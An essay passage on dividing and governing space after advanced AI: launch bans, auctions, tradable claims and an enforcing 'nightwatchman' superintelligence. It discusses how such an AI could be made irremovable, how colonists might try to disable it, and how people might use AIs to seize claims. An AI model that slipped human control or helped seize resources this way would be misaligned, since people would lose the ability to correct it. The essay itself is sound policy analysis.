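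A ban that simply expires also fails to prevent a race. On 22 April 1889, the US government opened about two million acres of Oklahoma to settlers, who had to wait at the border until noon. Tens of thousands of people then rushed in, but others, later nicknamed "sooners", had sneaked in early and taken many of the best plots. If first possession still applied when a launch ban ended, everyone would spend the waiting period building launchers.

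Spending limits reduce the waste directly. In Wei Dai's contest, if a rule capped each player's spending at 1% of a galaxy, the two players would still split the prize equally, but each would end up with 0.99 of a galaxy instead of 0.75.

Speed limits involve a harder trade-off. Flying at 99.9% of light speed takes ten times the resources of flying at 99%, but a 99% limit could mean forgoing up to a third of the galaxies that are reachable at all. At 80%, probes could reach less than a fifth as many galaxies as at 99%. A speed limit also prevents anyone from overtaking a rival who left earlier and flies at the limit, so it works best alongside a common launch date.

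Assigned claims remove the prize for racing. If the second galaxy already had an owner, and everyone expected that ownership to last, a rival would gain nothing by spending more to reach it. 80,000 Hours suggests allocating property in advance, or at least deciding how to settle disputes over it. But people may then compete over the allocation instead, just as rivals can gain by building up racing capacity before they bargain.

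A *singleton*, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI, so life under one could vary widely. A singleton could impose the other three instruments, but a bad one might be impossible to remove. Its orders also couldn't travel faster than light, so to rule a distant galaxy it would need agents there that already knew what to do.

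JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, sketches a partial version. Nobody may own enough resources to endanger a whole galaxy except one enforcer, which holds more so that it can stop anyone who exceeds the limit. But owners could get around the limit by pooling resources, and the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. Neighbours could instead act together against anyone who expands too far, but JordanStone doubts that this would last among billions of civilizations, since a few could decide that the limit was foolish and join together.

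### Dividing galaxies that nobody has reached

The most detailed recent plan for dividing space comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), people then give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons but keep control of everyday policy. The epilogue and a supplement on space cover "what type of auction you use to determine who gets how many galaxies". The AI Futures Project kept this out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

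The simplest allocation gives everyone an equal share. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, eight billion people would get 2.5 each. But galaxies aren't equally useful. Probes could reach Andromeda in about 2.5 million years, while the farthest reachable galaxies would take more than 10 billion. A share at the edge would be almost worthless to someone who wanted to visit it, although someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible might not mind.

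An auction lets people choose, but the result depends on what they bid with. The world's wealth averages about $60,000 a person, or $480 trillion in total. If people spent all of it on 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $24,000, and someone with $60 billion could buy 2.5 million of them. If all bids added up to only 1% of the world's wealth, the same $60 billion could buy 250 million. That result might not last, because whoever held power a thousand years later could declare the auction unfair and reverse it.

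The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a fairer kind of auction in 1981. Castaways on an island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it, repeating the auction until nobody would prefer another person's purchases to their own. If space were auctioned this way, nobody's share would depend on how rich they had been on Earth. People who care most about the Milky Way could spend their tokens there, and others could buy many distant galaxies instead.

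Any such scheme has to define who can bid. Readers of the Plan A scenario have objected that if governments received shares in proportion to their populations, a dictator might permanently rule part of the universe. Giving shares to individuals would reduce that danger but not remove it, since someone who owned a galaxy could become a dictator there. The scenario includes universal bans on slavery and torture, and one reader suggested adding a right to leave.

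People could allocate resources in *tranches*, or instalments, instead of all at once. According to one critic, the supplement raises the idea of distributing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Later rounds could correct mistakes and include people who weren't yet born or were still reflecting during earlier rounds. But later rounds would also reward anyone who had made copies of themselves in the meantime. The rules could count all copies as one person, but it would be harder to deal with someone who raised thousands of children to share their aims.

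The same critic would rather release space by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and assigning each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. This seems to leave plenty of time, because a probe at 99% of light speed takes 1,010 years to cross the first shell. But a decision made on Earth takes 1,000 years to get there too. To meet the first probes at the boundary, it has to leave within about 10 years of the launch. In general, the time available at home is

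D/v − D/c

where *D* is the distance to the boundary and *v* is the probe's speed. At 99% of light speed, this comes to about one year for every 99 light-years. If people wanted longer to decide, settlers would have to wait at the boundary, and something would have to make them wait.

### Whether people should be able to sell their claims

Tradable claims could make one decade's wealth gap permanent. In the scenario's epilogue, as its critic describes it, a broad range of people receive claims and may then sell them, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up with many more galaxies than others. The critic objects that energy would extend lives as well as provide luxuries, and that someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Russia's privatization in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent, because citizens received vouchers for shares in state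 companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the industry.

Expecting such an outcome could do harm long before anyone owns a star. If people think that whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives will determine their position forever, they have a reason to take reckless risks before then and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement describes a version of this problem, and the scenario offers 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, though it would be hard to tell real altruism from an attempt to win the reward.

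The critic would make claims *inalienable*, meaning that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and US law restricts the transfer of most pension rights. But a ban on all transfers would block trades that leave both parties better off, such as an exchange between someone who wants one nearby star and someone who wants many distant ones. A rule could let people swap claims but forbid selling them for money.

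A group of buyers with a tenth of the world's wealth could offer $12,000 each to half of humanity, and many people alive today would find that hard to refuse. This weakens the objection, raised by a reader of the scenario, that there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt more than a small minority to sell. Refusing would be easier once people were rich, and the scenario's public dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. A waiting period before sales, which the supplement also suggests, would therefore remove much of the pressure to sell cheaply, though a seller could still regret the decision for a billion years.

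### Whether anyone would honour a claim

All these schemes assume that people will respect the claims. *Dos Capital*, an online essay about who would own what after advanced AI, asks why private property should last indefinitely "on the level of owning galaxies" when it isn't secure even on Earth. Another sceptic describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only as long as someone powerful enough upholds them. The Aztecs had gold but couldn't stop the Spanish from taking it. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to respect a person's title to a galaxy than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership.

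For the first few decades after superintelligence, institutions could plausibly grow out of existing ones if AIs are aligned in much the way companies now attempt, to serve users well and obey the law. Money and property might then survive because nobody had the time or the power to replace them. This is only weak evidence about what institutions will look like over the next million years.

If every AI is faithful to its principal, no AI will seize the stars for itself, but people might still use their AIs to seize them. A personal AI respects someone else's claim only if its principal wants it to or something stronger compels it, so a claim to a distant galaxy is worth little without an enforcer. A fair division would make enforcement easier, since fewer people would want to overturn it.

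### An enforcing AI on every probe

The supplement suggests that probes might have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought quotes this passage and develops it into a fuller proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people's property, enforces their contracts, defends them from attack and does nothing else. The proposal would work as follows:

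1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman. People first take time to decide on its design and rules. They might delay launches until technology has almost stopped improving, so that they know which dangers it has to guard against.
2. At the destination, the nightwatchman remains more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
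3. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and it blocks launches that break the rules against racing.
4. It enforces a narrow code, which forbids people to violate property rights, destroy the universe or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists otherwise govern themselves.
5. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote, and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

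The copying rule makes the system cover everyone. If each of the first colonies has a nightwatchman, and no colony can send out a probe without one, every later colony will have one too. A single launch that escaped would found a line of colonies outside the system. If space is defence-dominant, the nightwatchmen might never be able to remove those colonies, so the scheme needs a launch ban that works perfectly until the scheme begins.

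A nightwatchman would take orders from no individual, so it would not be a personal AI. Colonists could still have personal AIs, but these could not overrule it. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could also enforce voluntary contracts. For example, one in Andromeda could check from the start whether Andy was running the copies of Earl he had promised. Nightwatchmen might even collect taxes to fund research or defence against aliens.

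Racing alone might not justify such an elaborate system, but the code also covers dangers such as vacuum decay, which one reckless colony could inflict on all the others. JordanStone quotes Ord's observation that a civilization of 100 billion star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one in 100 billion chance per century of triggering a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so in a given century would be 63%. Such a catastrophe may be impossible. JordanStone's estimate of the probability that dangers of this kind are real varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

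### Updates, bugs and surveillance

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal would lock in whatever rules people chose. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but if they were too narrow or too easy to change, someone could get around them or rewrite them. Forethought's earlier advice to make new global institutions explicitly temporary is hard to apply here, because nobody could recall a nightwatchman designed to be impossible to defeat.

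Distance makes updates difficult. If authorities at opposite ends of the galaxy sent out conflicting changes at about the same time, colonies would first receive the change from the nearer end, so the original code would need a rule for deciding between the two. A warning about a new way to destroy the universe could also arrive too late. If two colonies 1,000 light-years apart discover the method within 1,000 years of each other, a warning from the first can't reach the second before the second discovers it, so each nightwatchman would have to recognize such dangers by itself.

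If all nightwatchmen shared a design, one bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought considers using several different designs, but this raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, then sharing one design means a 1% chance that every colony fails. With 50 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 40%, but each flaw affects only a fiftieth of the colonies. Using several designs is therefore better if the damage stays local, but much worse if a single colony can destroy everything.

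Aircraft engineers deal with a similar problem by running several differently designed computers side by side. If each probe carried three nightwatchmen and two of them had to agree, a colony would fail only if at least two designs were flawed. The chance of that is 0.03% in this example, assuming the designs' flaws are independent. But three teams that relied on the same mistaken theory of physics could all overlook the same danger.

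A nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable the nightwatchman itself. Forethought thinks this might mean monitoring every large industrial facility in a star system. The nightwatchman could detect launches by watching large flows of energy, without entering anyone's home. Preventing astronomical suffering would be more intrusive because the nightwatchman would have to check what computers were running, which could amount to reading the thoughts of people who live as software.

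Forethought proposes watching most closely for the worst harms and tolerating some tax evasion. It also suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the expansion of space had carried groups of galaxies too far apart for a catastrophe in one to spread to the others. Most of the lives that will ever exist might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance. But nobody would then prevent cruelty inside a galaxy.

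Forethought doesn't think anyone should trust today's governments with this kind of power, since software that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. Its support depends on whether engineers can build AIs that provably enforce the narrow code and nothing else, and it would probably oppose the idea if they can't.

That condition is hard to meet, since nobody can yet prove much about what a large AI system will do. It is also in tension with the plan for updates, because a proof that an AI will enforce its code protects colonists only while the code stays narrow, and an authority that can add prohibitions can widen it. The guarantee would therefore have to cover the procedure for changing the rules as well as the AI that enforces them, for instance by permanently barring some kinds of rule.

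### The case against settling space

Some critics would rather people didn't settle space. Drawing on work by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Nautilus* in 2018 that settling space could make human extinction more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney recommends giving up large-scale settlement, at least for the foreseeable future, partly because rival colonies could turn asteroids into weapons.

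Torres claims that settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own cultures, until some of them could barely understand each other. Groups that don't trust each other arm themselves, and even defensive weapons look threatening to a neighbour. On Earth, a government can stop this escalation by keeping order. Torres thinks no government could do so in space because it would respond too late. A radio message takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship at a quarter of light speed would take about 80.

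Torres argues that threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either. With billions of civilizations, a victim might not know who had attacked. Some weapons might also destroy the victim before it could respond, so even a peaceful civilization that feared its neighbour might decide to strike first.

Ćirković replies that wars between the stars would make little sense. He expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance and logistics. Like Sandberg, he notes that defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Even if settlers had taken 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would need the mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns and take at least 10 million years to work, which would give its targets time to prepare.

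He rejects the assumption that our descendants would remain aggressive. People inherited much of their hostility and territorial instinct from natural selection, and minds that run as software might lack them. He adds that people on Earth will become more varied as they redesign themselves, and will live much closer to their enemies than settlers around different stars. He argues that if diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, which he finds repugnant.

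Staying on Earth has its own dangers. Humanity would remain exposed to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. If there are aliens, they could take the resources that humanity gave up, and Earth would have no colonies to help defend it.

Ćirković's argument about defence is persuasive against wars of plunder, but it is weaker support for the idea that settlers could safely do without common rules, because racers would still compete for the billions of undefended stars he describes. Strong defences around each star also wouldn't protect it from vacuum decay. He calls the belief that vacuum decay is possible "pure speculation", but that isn't evidence that it is impossible.

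JordanStone describes options between settling everywhere and staying home. Machines could gather energy from other stars without founding independent societies, or people could live in virtual worlds, unable to affect anything outside them. People might also come to want less from space, as happened with Antarctica. Many once expected to mine it but now value it as a nature reserve and a place for research.

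Leaving space unsettled would still take a great deal of government, because a launch ban would have to be enforced indefinitely, and one person with a share of the Sun's output could break it in a minute. If the ban had a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within 700 years. Unless people had also agreed on rules for what would happen after the ban failed, the race to settle space would then begin without any.
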